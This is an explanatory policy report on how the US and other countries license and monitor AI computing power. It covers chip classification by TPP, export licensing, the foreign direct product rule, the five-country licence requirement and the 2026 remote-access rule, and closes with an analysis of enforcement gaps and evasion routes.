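# Licensing and monitoring of AI computing power across countries, and the enforcement gaps between them

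## Why governments control computing power, and which governments can

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. Since October 2022, the United States has used its export law to decide which foreign buyers can get the most advanced ones. Many other countries host such data centres or pass chips on to other countries, usually under lighter rules. A company that cannot get a licence in one country can therefore look for the same chips in another, or rent time on them.

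The official American reasons for controlling computing power are military. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, states that advanced chips are used to train AI models that can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. AI safety researchers often have a different aim for the same tools, which is to let governments see who is building the most capable systems and stop a reckless project before it finishes.

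### Why chips rather than data or code

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full explanation of why a government that wants to influence the result should focus on compute. Part of its argument is that compute matters a lot. The amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The amount a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, and those who want to stay at the front have to keep buying them.

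Governments also control computing power because it is physical, which makes it easier to restrict than algorithms. The same researchers estimate that an AI supercomputer with 20,000 H100s (the H100 is a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia) draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A large site can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and a grid connection, so it is hard to build quietly. Hardware owners can also shut other people out, and computing power that one user is using is not available to others. But anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

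Officials can also count chips and compare their printed specifications, which nobody can do with talent. And very few firms make them.

These properties are real but weaker in practice than they sound. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. This estimate is about as good as outsiders can get, because chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. A government with the power to demand sales records could do better. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. Most AI development happens on rented chips, so only the owner of the machines is in a position to know who the user is, and the owner may not have asked.

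### The objection from efficiency

The main argument against controlling computing power is that software keeps improving. A developer with better algorithms needs fewer chips to reach the same result, so a limit on chips gradually loses its effect. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 20,000 chips today, then at the slow rate a developer could train its equal in the same time on about 740 chips three years from now. At the fast rate, the developer would need about 330 chips after one year and about six after two.

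*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for chips with built-in compliance mechanisms, offers a decent reply. It points out that the advances that lower compute requirements typically also make the largest training runs more efficient. They therefore push the frontier forward too, and whoever has the most compute still has an advantage. How reassuring this is depends on what the controls are for. A government that wants to keep a rival behind, which is close to what BIS says about China's military, can accept falling requirements as long as its own side benefits too. But the reply doesn't address a fixed danger, such as a model that can help design a pathogen, because that model will sooner or later fit on hardware that nobody is monitoring.

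A large training run is also only one way to get a capable model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists others: spending more compute when the model answers, copying a stronger model's abilities into a smaller one (distillation), and fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. These methods weaken the case for legal thresholds based only on the size of a training run more than they weaken the case for limits on chips, because a company that serves millions of users needs many chips however it got its model.

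The same is largely true of distributed training, in which a developer splits one run among many sites linked over the internet. This weakens rules that rely on spotting large clusters, as Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, but the developer still has to get the chips from someone.

### One chip's route, and whose law applies

Nvidia designs chips like the H100 in the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, printing the circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC then usually packages each chip with high-speed memory from one of three suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea or Micron of the United States. Other companies mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) places this work in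 Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico, and describes it as much harder to trace than the earlier steps because it involves so many components. A distributor may buy and resell the servers before they reach a data centre, whose operator rents out computing time to customers who may be on another continent.

Each government has direct power over what happens on its own soil. The United States claims a good deal more than that.

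| Step | Usual place | Direct legal power | How US law reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | United States | Directly |
| Fabrication and packaging | Taiwan | Taiwan | Rules on foreign-made goods that depend on US technology |
| Server assembly | Asia, United States, Mexico | The assembling country | Licences for export and re-export |
| Distribution | A transit country | The transit country | Licences for re-export |
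| Data centre | The host country | The host country | Licence conditions on the chips' recipient |
| Rental | Provider in the host country, customer anywhere | The host country and the customer's own | Rules on remote access, issued in November 2026 |

The American claim in the second row extends to foundries and packaging companies in other countries, under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). When such a company ships an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip unless the company shows otherwise. The company needs more than its customer's word. It can, for instance, provide a datasheet from a designer that BIS has approved or, if the packaging also meets BIS's conditions, attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

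The chip gets harder to monitor as it moves along this route. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each step is using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Lithography machines score 10,000. Advanced packaging, about 90% of it TSMC's, scores 8,100, and high-speed memory scores 4,174. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, roughly the same as a market split equally among seven firms. A regulator at the top of the chain deals with one or two companies, while one at the bottom, where the refused customer turns up, must deal with the big cloud companies, many smaller ones, and the resellers who supply them.

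No government controls the whole chip supply chain. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that American design and cloud firms rely on Asian fabrication, memory and assembly, while the foundries rely on foreign equipment and materials. China is mostly the dependent party because it remains behind in several of the advanced steps, but it has leverage at the start of the chain, where it produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in electronics. According to Akimitsu, China began licensing gallium exports in 2023 and banned shipments to the United States in 2024. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a higher price hardly matters to buyers, but losing the supply entirely would.

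The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea can each interrupt the supply of AI chips. Most host and transit countries cannot, but unlike the supplier countries, they have police, customs officers and courts where the chips are.

### Putting a number on a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, US regulators score them. The score is total processing performance, or TPP, and the 2025 text from the Bureau of Industry and Security defines it like this:

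TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third, a calculation AI models do repeatedly. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each of these calculations as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" may be the trillions of operations per second listed on the maker's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

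For the H100, Nvidia gives a peak of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. The asterisk matters. That rate relies on sparsity, a shortcut for networks in which many of the values are zero, and Nvidia says elsewhere that the shortcut doubles standard performance. The legal definition allows only the rate without it. So:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second

1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832, or about 15,800 TPP

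The H100 runs at half the speed with 16-bit numbers, but its score is the same. The formula includes bit length so that a maker can't lower a chip's score by quoting a slower rate at higher precision. The plug-in card version of the H100 is slower and scores about 12,100. Both versions are far above 4,800, the score at which the 2025 text put a chip in its top category on this measure alone.

TPP doesn't account for memory or the speed of the links between chips. Both affect how useful a chip is for large models, so two chips with the same TPP can differ considerably in their value to a developer. TPP also measures a chip's maximum processing speed, not the total computation used in a training run, which regulators measure separately in FLOP (floating-point operations).

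### Four ways to control compute

The US system works mainly by licensing shipments. An exporter asks for permission to send a particular chip to a particular buyer or place, or for a particular use. Under US law, controls still apply to the physical chip after export, so a later owner may also need permission to send it to another country.

Renters can use a chip without taking possession of it. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that a Chinese company that cannot legally buy a cutting-edge Nvidia processor could still rent time on one. *Licensing remote use* means requiring permission for the rental itself, or for supplying chips to a data centre that will rent them out. The United States issued rules to restrict such access in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

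*Checking customers* is the duty of a seller or cloud provider to find out who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the product for. Governments often attach this duty to some other permission. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made certain shipping licences conditional on the recipient screening its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Applicants also had to list any remote users that were located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) had its headquarters there. An independent laboratory had to test each shipment before it left the United States, to confirm that the chips matched the application.

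The remaining method is *tracking hardware*, which means knowing where a chip is after the sale. The fullest version is still only a proposal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes an international scheme that would follow every new AI chip within its scope from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility. The narrow supply chain makes the idea plausible, since fewer than 20 fabrication plants would need to be monitored, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

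The four controls depend on each other. A chip can be at its licensed location, as confirmed by the tracker, while a company that would not have been allowed to buy it uses it. Only the provider's customer check would catch this, and that check is only as reliable as the documents the customer provides.

### What counts as an enforcement gap

An enforcement gap is a difference between two countries' rules, or between a rule and its enforcement, that lets a user who was refused computing power get it anyway.

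The last few words narrow it a good deal. Two countries can have very different laws without any gap between them, if no refused buyer can make use of the difference. A Chinese developer that switches to Chinese-made chips, or trains a smaller model on a weaker chip it may legally buy, has not found a gap either. The controls have cost it something, which is what they are for. (Whether they cost it enough is a separate matter.)

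US law restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still pay to use the same chips in data centres in other countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed International, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore that is suspected of selling Chinese companies this kind of access.

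The other kind of gap is harder to see because a rule already exists. Since November 2023 an exporter has needed a US licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement. Quartz (2026) reports that the bureau did so because of questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained high-end Nvidia chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Any such unlicensed exports would have broken the 2023 rule, whereas stopping rentals required a new one.

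## Licensing the shipment of chips

A company that wants to ship AI chips out of the United States determines for itself whether it needs a licence, and BIS reviews the sale beforehand only if the company applies for one. If the company misjudges the buyer, or chooses not to investigate closely, the chips leave without government review. Much of the disagreement over chip licensing is therefore about which sales should require BIS review.

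### How a shipment gets a licence

A US distributor with an order for 1,000 H100s may need a licence to ship them, depending mainly on how the chips are classified, where they are going, who will receive them and what the recipient will do with them. BIS puts classification and destination first.

Classification means finding the product on the US control list. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. Since October 2023 the chip entry has had two performance categories. Both use TPP, the processing score, and performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

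| Category | First test | Alternative test |
|---|---|---|
| Top (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800, and density from 1.6 to just under 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip has to meet only one of the two tests in its row. The density test stops a maker from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each score below 4,800. For example, a 300-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of about 6.7, so it falls in the top category with less than half the 4,800 TPP threshold. The H100 qualifies on TPP alone, at about 15,800. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the main changes BIS made in November 2026, which do not include these thresholds.

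The distributor then looks up the destination in the country groups set by US law. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, while D:1 and D:4 are separate lists based on national security and missile technology. According to Morrison Foerster, advanced chips now need a licence for shipment to all three groups and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

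Germany is on none of these lists, but a distributor with a German order still has to check who the buyer is, because the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies applies there too. The requirement also covers companies from the other D:5 countries and Macau. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026) advises exporters to trace every customer's ownership to the top, wherever the customer operates. The buyer may also be on the Entity List, the US list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled items, and BIS usually refuses those licences.

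Some uses require a licence too. BIS added one such requirement in its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies.

For the 1,000 H100s, assuming that the end use raises no problem, the answer varies by buyer:

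| Buyer | Does the seller need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company in China | Yes |
| Its subsidiary in Germany | Yes, because of the parent |
| A Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes, because of the destination |
| A US cloud company's data centre in Malaysia | No, if the seller reports the shipment |
| A German company in Germany | No |

A seller that would otherwise need a licence may qualify for an exception, a standing permission for a type of sale. JD Supra's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations* describes two exceptions for chips that are not for data centres. The exception for D:5 countries and Macau requires the exporter to notify BIS, while the one for D:1 and D:4 countries does not. Neither would cover the distributor's H100s, because the H100 is a data-centre chip.

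The remaining option is to apply for a license, which the distributor does through BIS's online system. BIS and the other agencies that review applications then decide under a published policy. The policy may call for *case-by-case review*, in which they consider the particular sale, or a *presumption of denial*, in which they refuse the license unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. Few companies apply when denial is likely, so the policy also affects how many sales BIS learns about.

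An approved licence doesn't let the buyer resell the chips freely. US law covers transfers within the country that received the chips, as well as re-exports to other countries. If a Malaysian company with a licence to receive the H100s wants to sell them to another company across town, it has to go through the same checks.

### Direct sales to China

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to export advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026), changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are within these limits. BIS expected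 to receive about 100 more applications a year because of the change.

A TPP of 21,000 is more than four times the score that puts a chip in the top category. BIS starts to look closely at chips that reach the lower score, but it can still allow China to have more powerful ones.

To protect supply for American customers, the applicant must certify that the United States has enough of the product to avoid delaying any US order, and that production for China will not take foundry capacity away from chips of similar or greater power for US users. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. For instance, if US customers have received 600,000 H200s, customers in China and Macau can receive up to 300,000.

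The cap limits China's share of a product, so the number of chips China can buy rises with American sales. It also applies to each product separately, so a second chip model within the performance limits would bring a second allowance.

The independent laboratory that tests the chips before export must be headquartered in the United States, with no Chinese parent and no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample from each batch rather than every chip. Testing should catch a seller that ships a more powerful model than it declared, but it can't show what happens to the chips in China. For that, BIS relies on the customer screening and lists of remote users that the applicant must provide.

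The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Under the Federal Register text, the presumption of denial still applies if a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia orders the same H200s, or if a company wants to re-export H200s to China from a third country. A Chinese developer therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for chips at home than for chips abroad. This seems backwards if the aim is to keep computing power out of China, but it makes more sense if BIS wants Chinese purchases to go through one channel, where it can count the chips and have them tested.

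BIS mentions no change to these terms in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

### Chips made outside the United States

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and they can travel to a server factory and then a data centre without entering the United States. US export controls still apply to them under the *foreign direct product rule*, which covers a product made abroad if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant that depends on them. Because advanced chipmaking relies on American design software and equipment, in practice the rule covers the advanced chips used for AI.

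BIS widened the rule in stages. The version for advanced computing at first applied to chips bound for China and Macau. The legal alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* says that in 2023 BIS extended it to the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, except some that also appear on lists of friendlier countries. BIS also extended the rule to any destination when the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a country of concern. The rule now covers every destination, whoever the buyer is. Morrison Foerster calls it a major development that BIS kept this worldwide reach in November 2026 while repealing much else.

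US law applies to chips worldwide but doesn't require a licence for every destination. A chip made in Taiwan for a German company is subject to US law, for example, but the seller doesn't currently need a licence to deliver it. BIS already claims authority over such chips, so to add a country to the list of destinations that require a licence, it only has to announce the new requirement.

The rule works best on companies that depend on the United States. Nvidia is American, and TSMC would struggle to make advanced chips without American tools and customers. Either would lose far more from breaking US export law than it could gain from one sale. The November rule also tightened the presumption about chips leaving foundries, with fewer ways to overcome it when the chip's designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement.

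US penalties are a weaker threat to resellers further down the supply chain. BIS can fine a reseller that has money or business in the United States, and it can put a foreign company on the Entity List. But only local authorities can open crates in a foreign warehouse or seize the servers, and the reseller may not have broken any local law. A shell company set up for a single order also has little reason to worry about losing access to American goods.

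Once chips are running in a foreign data centre, the main thing Washington controls is the next shipment. When BIS confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences, it also told genuine data-centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing chips they already had, as Wise, Leonard and Young report.

### How the rules reached this point

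The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. Besides controlling goods, BIS required "U.S. persons" to get a licence for specific activities that supported the development or production of certain chips in China. To soften the immediate effect on the supply chain, it also issued a temporary general licence for some manufacturing in China of items meant for use elsewhere.

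A year later, BIS extended the controls to more chips and began applying them based on where the buyer or its parent company is headquartered, as *US Department of Commerce Continues to Expand Export Controls Related to Semiconductors* explains. Without the second change, a Chinese company could have avoided the controls by ordering through an office in another country.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS extended chip licensing to the whole world with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies had largely unrestricted access to chips, and embargoed countries such as China had none. The rule capped the computing power that each country in the middle tier could import, and *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) counts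 more than 120 countries in that tier. The rule also controlled the export of *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training, for certain advanced models whose developers had not published them.

Industry and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce the rule. But BIS left it in the regulations for another 18 months. In June 2026 eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the online text of the relevant section, still required a licence for top-category chips going to "any destination worldwide", so an exporter formally needed a licence or an exception to send an H100 to Canada.

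The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 parent-company requirement for top-category chips into the new worldwide provision. When BIS stopped enforcing the new parts, exporters could not be sure whether the older requirement had lapsed as well, and BIS did not settle the question until its guidance of 31 May 2026. For about a year, a seller with a Chinese-owned customer in Malaysia could believe, or claim to believe, that it needed no licence. The gap came from bad drafting in Washington, not from anything a foreign government did.

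The November 2026 rule finally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Gayed, the parts that BIS deleted include the country tiers, the caps and the control on model weights. Gayed, who writes for investors, welcomes the repeal and calls the caps an unworkable system of rationing. That may be right, but BIS never enforced the caps, so nobody knows how they would have worked.

### Licences for five more countries

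BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with the older country groups and a short list of additions. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement also covers re-exports to these countries and transfers within them, so it applies to local resellers as well as to Nvidia and its distributors. Morrison Foerster notes a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way. The rule is interim, and BIS could still revise it. Public comments are open until 19 January 2027.

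The five-country licence requirement has a large exclusion for sales in which the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier market. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google can keep bringing in chips without waiting for BIS, while a Singaporean cloud company competing for the same customers needs a licence and may not get one.

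In return for the exclusion, BIS requires whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips to report to it. According to Gayed, the reports are monthly, with the first cycle beginning on 1 December 2026. Reporting is a much weaker check than licensing, because BIS can refuse a licence before the chips move, but by the time it reads a monthly report they may already be in use.

The case for treating American companies differently is that BIS can punish them for false reports in ways that it can't punish a small foreign reseller. A US cloud company has its executives, assets and most of its business within the jurisdiction of American courts. The exclusion also saves BIS from reviewing orders from some of the largest and best-known buyers.

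But the nationality of a data centre's owner is a poor guide to who uses the machines. A Chinese company can rent from an American provider as well as from a Malaysian one. BIS addresses this through the remote-access part of the rule, which applies to data centres wherever they are. BIS's summary lists no general exemption from that part for American owners. The exclusion does little harm to security if the remote-access part works, but if it doesn't, BIS has given up its chance to stop the shipment beforehand.

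### Why these five countries?

BIS justifies the list by the risk of diversion, meaning that chips end up with a user or in a place other than the one declared. It calls the risk in the five countries "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and "unacceptable" in the background section. These descriptions require different evidence, because a country could have more diversion than average without having so much that every sale to a local company needs government approval.

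BIS published little of either kind. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises the rule for giving no country-by-country account of the evidence. It also criticises BIS for not showing how much diversion new licences would prevent compared with better enforcement of existing rules, which seems to me the more serious criticism for policy.

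Officials may have good evidence that they cannot publish. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, and the council works with classified intelligence. The public evidence supports part of the list at best. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company under investigation in both countries, has bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia, according to Garekar. Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations over server purchases. But renting computing power to Chinese companies was legal until November 2026, and the remote-access part of the rule now covers it. Such cases are weak evidence that chips sold to Singapore or Malaysia are being diverted, and have no bearing on Brazil.

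However well the list is chosen, a reseller that can no longer easily get chips into Malaysia can set up in a sixth country, where a locally owned company can still buy H100s without BIS reviewing the sale. The Commerce Secretary can add that country to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. But someone has to notice the trade first, and the new monthly reports won't help much because they cover American-owned buyers in the original five countries.

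Moving to a sixth country helps a refused buyer that hides its ownership, or a local company that intends to resell. A Chinese company that orders under its own name still needs a licence there because of the parent-company test. In a listed country, BIS screens the buyer and can compare its application with intelligence reports and other applications. Elsewhere, only the seller screens the buyer, and the seller has an incentive to approve the sale.

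The AI Diffusion Rule covered every destination, so trade could not have escaped it by moving to another country. But its licensing system also burdened countries with no record of diversion, and their objections helped to end the rule. BIS now relies on a list of countries and accepts the risk that trade will shift to unlisted ones before it can update the list. In early December 2026, the list was less than three weeks old, too recent for shipment data to show whether this was happening.

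## Licensing remote use of chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not get a licence to buy 1,000 H100s could rent the same number in another country without asking BIS. BIS now restricts large rentals of this kind indirectly, by requiring a licence to supply the data centre with chips.

### Why renting was not an export

Export controls apply to goods, software and technical information that one party sends to another. A company that rents chips remotely sends in data and gets back results, while the chips stay in place. In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion (a written answer to a question about how its regulations apply) that its regulations did not cover the supply of computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this view in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the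 law firm Wiley Rein, recounts this history and describes similar opinions about software. Under those opinions, an American company could let foreign customers run a program on its server without exporting the program, provided that they couldn't download it and didn't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

These opinions mattered little for AI until the chip controls of October 2022. After that, each new limit on sales made renting more attractive.

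BIS has required customer screening for chip sales to China since January 2026, but this addresses only a small part of the problem of remote use. It does not cover data centres in Malaysia or Japan that rent computing power directly to Chinese customers.

The November rule covers those data centres, but BIS did not declare that renting is an export. Wiley Rein says the rule "materially narrows" the older position without entirely overturning it. News accounts such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describe the rule as treating remote access as an export. That is close to the practical effect, but legally the licence is for exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips, so the rule gives BIS no power over a rental that involves no chips subject to US law.

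### What section 744.24 requires

Under the new control, section 744.24 of the US export regulations, a server maker that sells H100s to a Japanese cloud company for a data centre near Tokyo, for example, needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The sale would not normally need a licence.

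Under BIS's customer test, the control covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power supplied "to or for" such a company. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the control by renting through a Singaporean reseller, and probably can't by paying another company to train a model on its behalf.

US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided the facts. BIS also expects data centres, foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether people or companies in the D:5 countries or Macau own any part of them, directly or indirectly.

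The section applies to chips in both of the US performance categories and to computers that contain them, according to Morrison Foerster. It also removes the *de minimis* exemption, which often lets re-exporters ignore US rules for a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Building the chips into a foreign server therefore doesn't remove the licence requirement.

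BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, which creates an odd difference between buying and renting. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary faces a presumption of denial if it applies to buy H200s, but a Malaysian data centre that applies for a licence to rent H200s to the same subsidiary gets a case-by-case review. One possible defence is that a data centre can cut off a customer who breaks the licence conditions, whereas chips are hard to recover once sold.

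### Counting to 12 million

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number that reaches the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A tenant can therefore have up to 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the practical limit is 94 servers, or 752 chips. Newer chips score higher, so the limit is lower for them. For a chip that scored 40,000, it would be 300 chips.

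The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Assuming that the supplier knows who the tenants are, and leaving aside any separate licence requirement for the destination, the rule works out like this:

| Chips rented out | Total TPP | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
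|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s to one Chinese-owned tenant at one site | 11.1 million | No |
| 758 H100s to the same tenant at one site | Just over 12 million | Yes |
| 400 H100s to that tenant at each of two linked sites | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 400 H100s to that tenant at each of two unlinked sites | 6.3 million per site | No |
| 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese-owned tenants at one site | 12.7 million if added together | Unclear |
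| 5,000 H100s to a German-owned tenant | None that counts | No |

BIS describes the test in two ways, so it is unclear whether the compute supplied to the two unrelated tenants should be combined. Its summary of the rule refers to data centres that supply significant volumes of compute to "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, which suggests adding the tenants' compute together. Its longer explanation refers to "an entity", which suggests counting each tenant separately. The law firms differ in the same way, with Morrison Foerster using the plural and Wiley Rein the singular.

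A data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, 7,000 in all, without a licence if BIS counts each tenant separately, but only 757 in total if BIS adds the tenants' chips together. A cautious operator will assume that BIS adds them together, at least until it clarifies the point.

Shared cloud platforms also make it difficult to count the chips available to a customer. A customer that leases 700 particular chips has access to 700, but a customer of a large shared pool may use 50 one day and 2,000 the next. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing power that serves Chinese-owned customers separate from the rest. It also identifies the threshold and the method of adding sites together as subjects for industry to address in public comments.

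The threshold also doesn't account for how long the chips are used. Because TPP measures speed, a tenant with 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while a tenant with 5,000 for one month exceeds it, even though the first gets more computing (8,400 chip-months, compared with 5,000). A limit on total FLOP would treat them more consistently, but the operator would have to measure what each customer used, which is much harder than counting chips.

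BIS says it wants the 12 million threshold to restrict computing power at a level that can train or run advanced models. The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s, less than 4% of a 20,000-chip AI supercomputer, so it is low by the standards of the largest developers. That many chips is still enough for a good deal of fine-tuning and for serving a model to many customers.

### Changes of use and existing customers

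A data centre may buy chips to serve German customers and take on a Chinese customer a year later. The original seller did nothing wrong, because only its knowledge at the time of the sale counts. BIS treats the change of customer as a transfer within the country, even if the chips stay in the same racks, so whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original purchase.

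This is probably the most ambitious part of the section, because a foreign company that rents out chips takes on a duty under American law when it signs a new customer, possibly years after it last dealt with an American supplier.

Data centres that already supplied Chinese-owned companies above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. They must have the licence by then, so applying on time may not be enough if BIS is slow. BIS warns that those without one will "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for a company that plans to keep expanding, because it would lose access to the next generation of chips, but less so for one that already has all the chips it wants.

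BIS exempts commercial recommendation systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show people, because it reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. Recommendation is a large business for Chinese internet companies, so without the exemption the rule would have restricted a lot of ordinary commerce. But a customer can use the same chips to recommend videos and then to train a language model. To know whether a customer qualifies, the operator needs to know what the customer is running, and most operators don't inspect their customers' work that closely.

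### Ways around the rule

A Chinese company could hide its ownership by renting through a company in a third country whose registered shareholders act on its behalf. The rule would still apply, because the true parent is Chinese, but the supplier may not find out. Companies can also avoid the rule legally. A startup founded in China can move its headquarters to Singapore, and if it has no Chinese parent, it seems to fall outside the rule. A Chinese investor with a minority stake may not count as a parent. BIS tells suppliers to look for *any* Chinese ownership or control, but only a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent triggers the licence requirement.

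A Chinese developer could split an order without false documents, renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres to get 7,000 in total while keeping each provider under the threshold. Answering users' questions would be easy to divide among the sites, because each can run its own copy of the model. Training one large model would be harder because the sites would have to exchange updates constantly, which might make them "linked". However, the definition of "linked" seems to have been written with a single operator's network in mind. If the developer connects the sites with its own software, each provider may see only an ordinary customer with a lot of internet traffic.

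No provider can detect this alone, because none knows what the others have rented out. BIS would need to collect customer records from all of them, including those below the threshold, and the licence requirement doesn't give it those records.

The knowledge test also gives suppliers a reason not to ask many questions. The law against deliberately avoiding knowledge is meant to prevent this, and should work reasonably well against a company that ignored an obvious warning, such as a new customer with no website ordering 3,000 chips. It is weaker against a company that did a standard check and accepted a plausible answer. The problem grows with each intermediary. The server maker asks the data centre about the customer, the data centre asks the reseller, and only the reseller deals with the customer directly. If the server maker and the data centre each keep a signed statement from the company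 they asked, both can say they didn't know.

The rule doesn't cover chips too weak to fall into either US performance category or chips made without American technology, so neither kind counts towards the 12 million. A Chinese company could ship Chinese-made chips to Malaysia and run them there, if it had any to spare.

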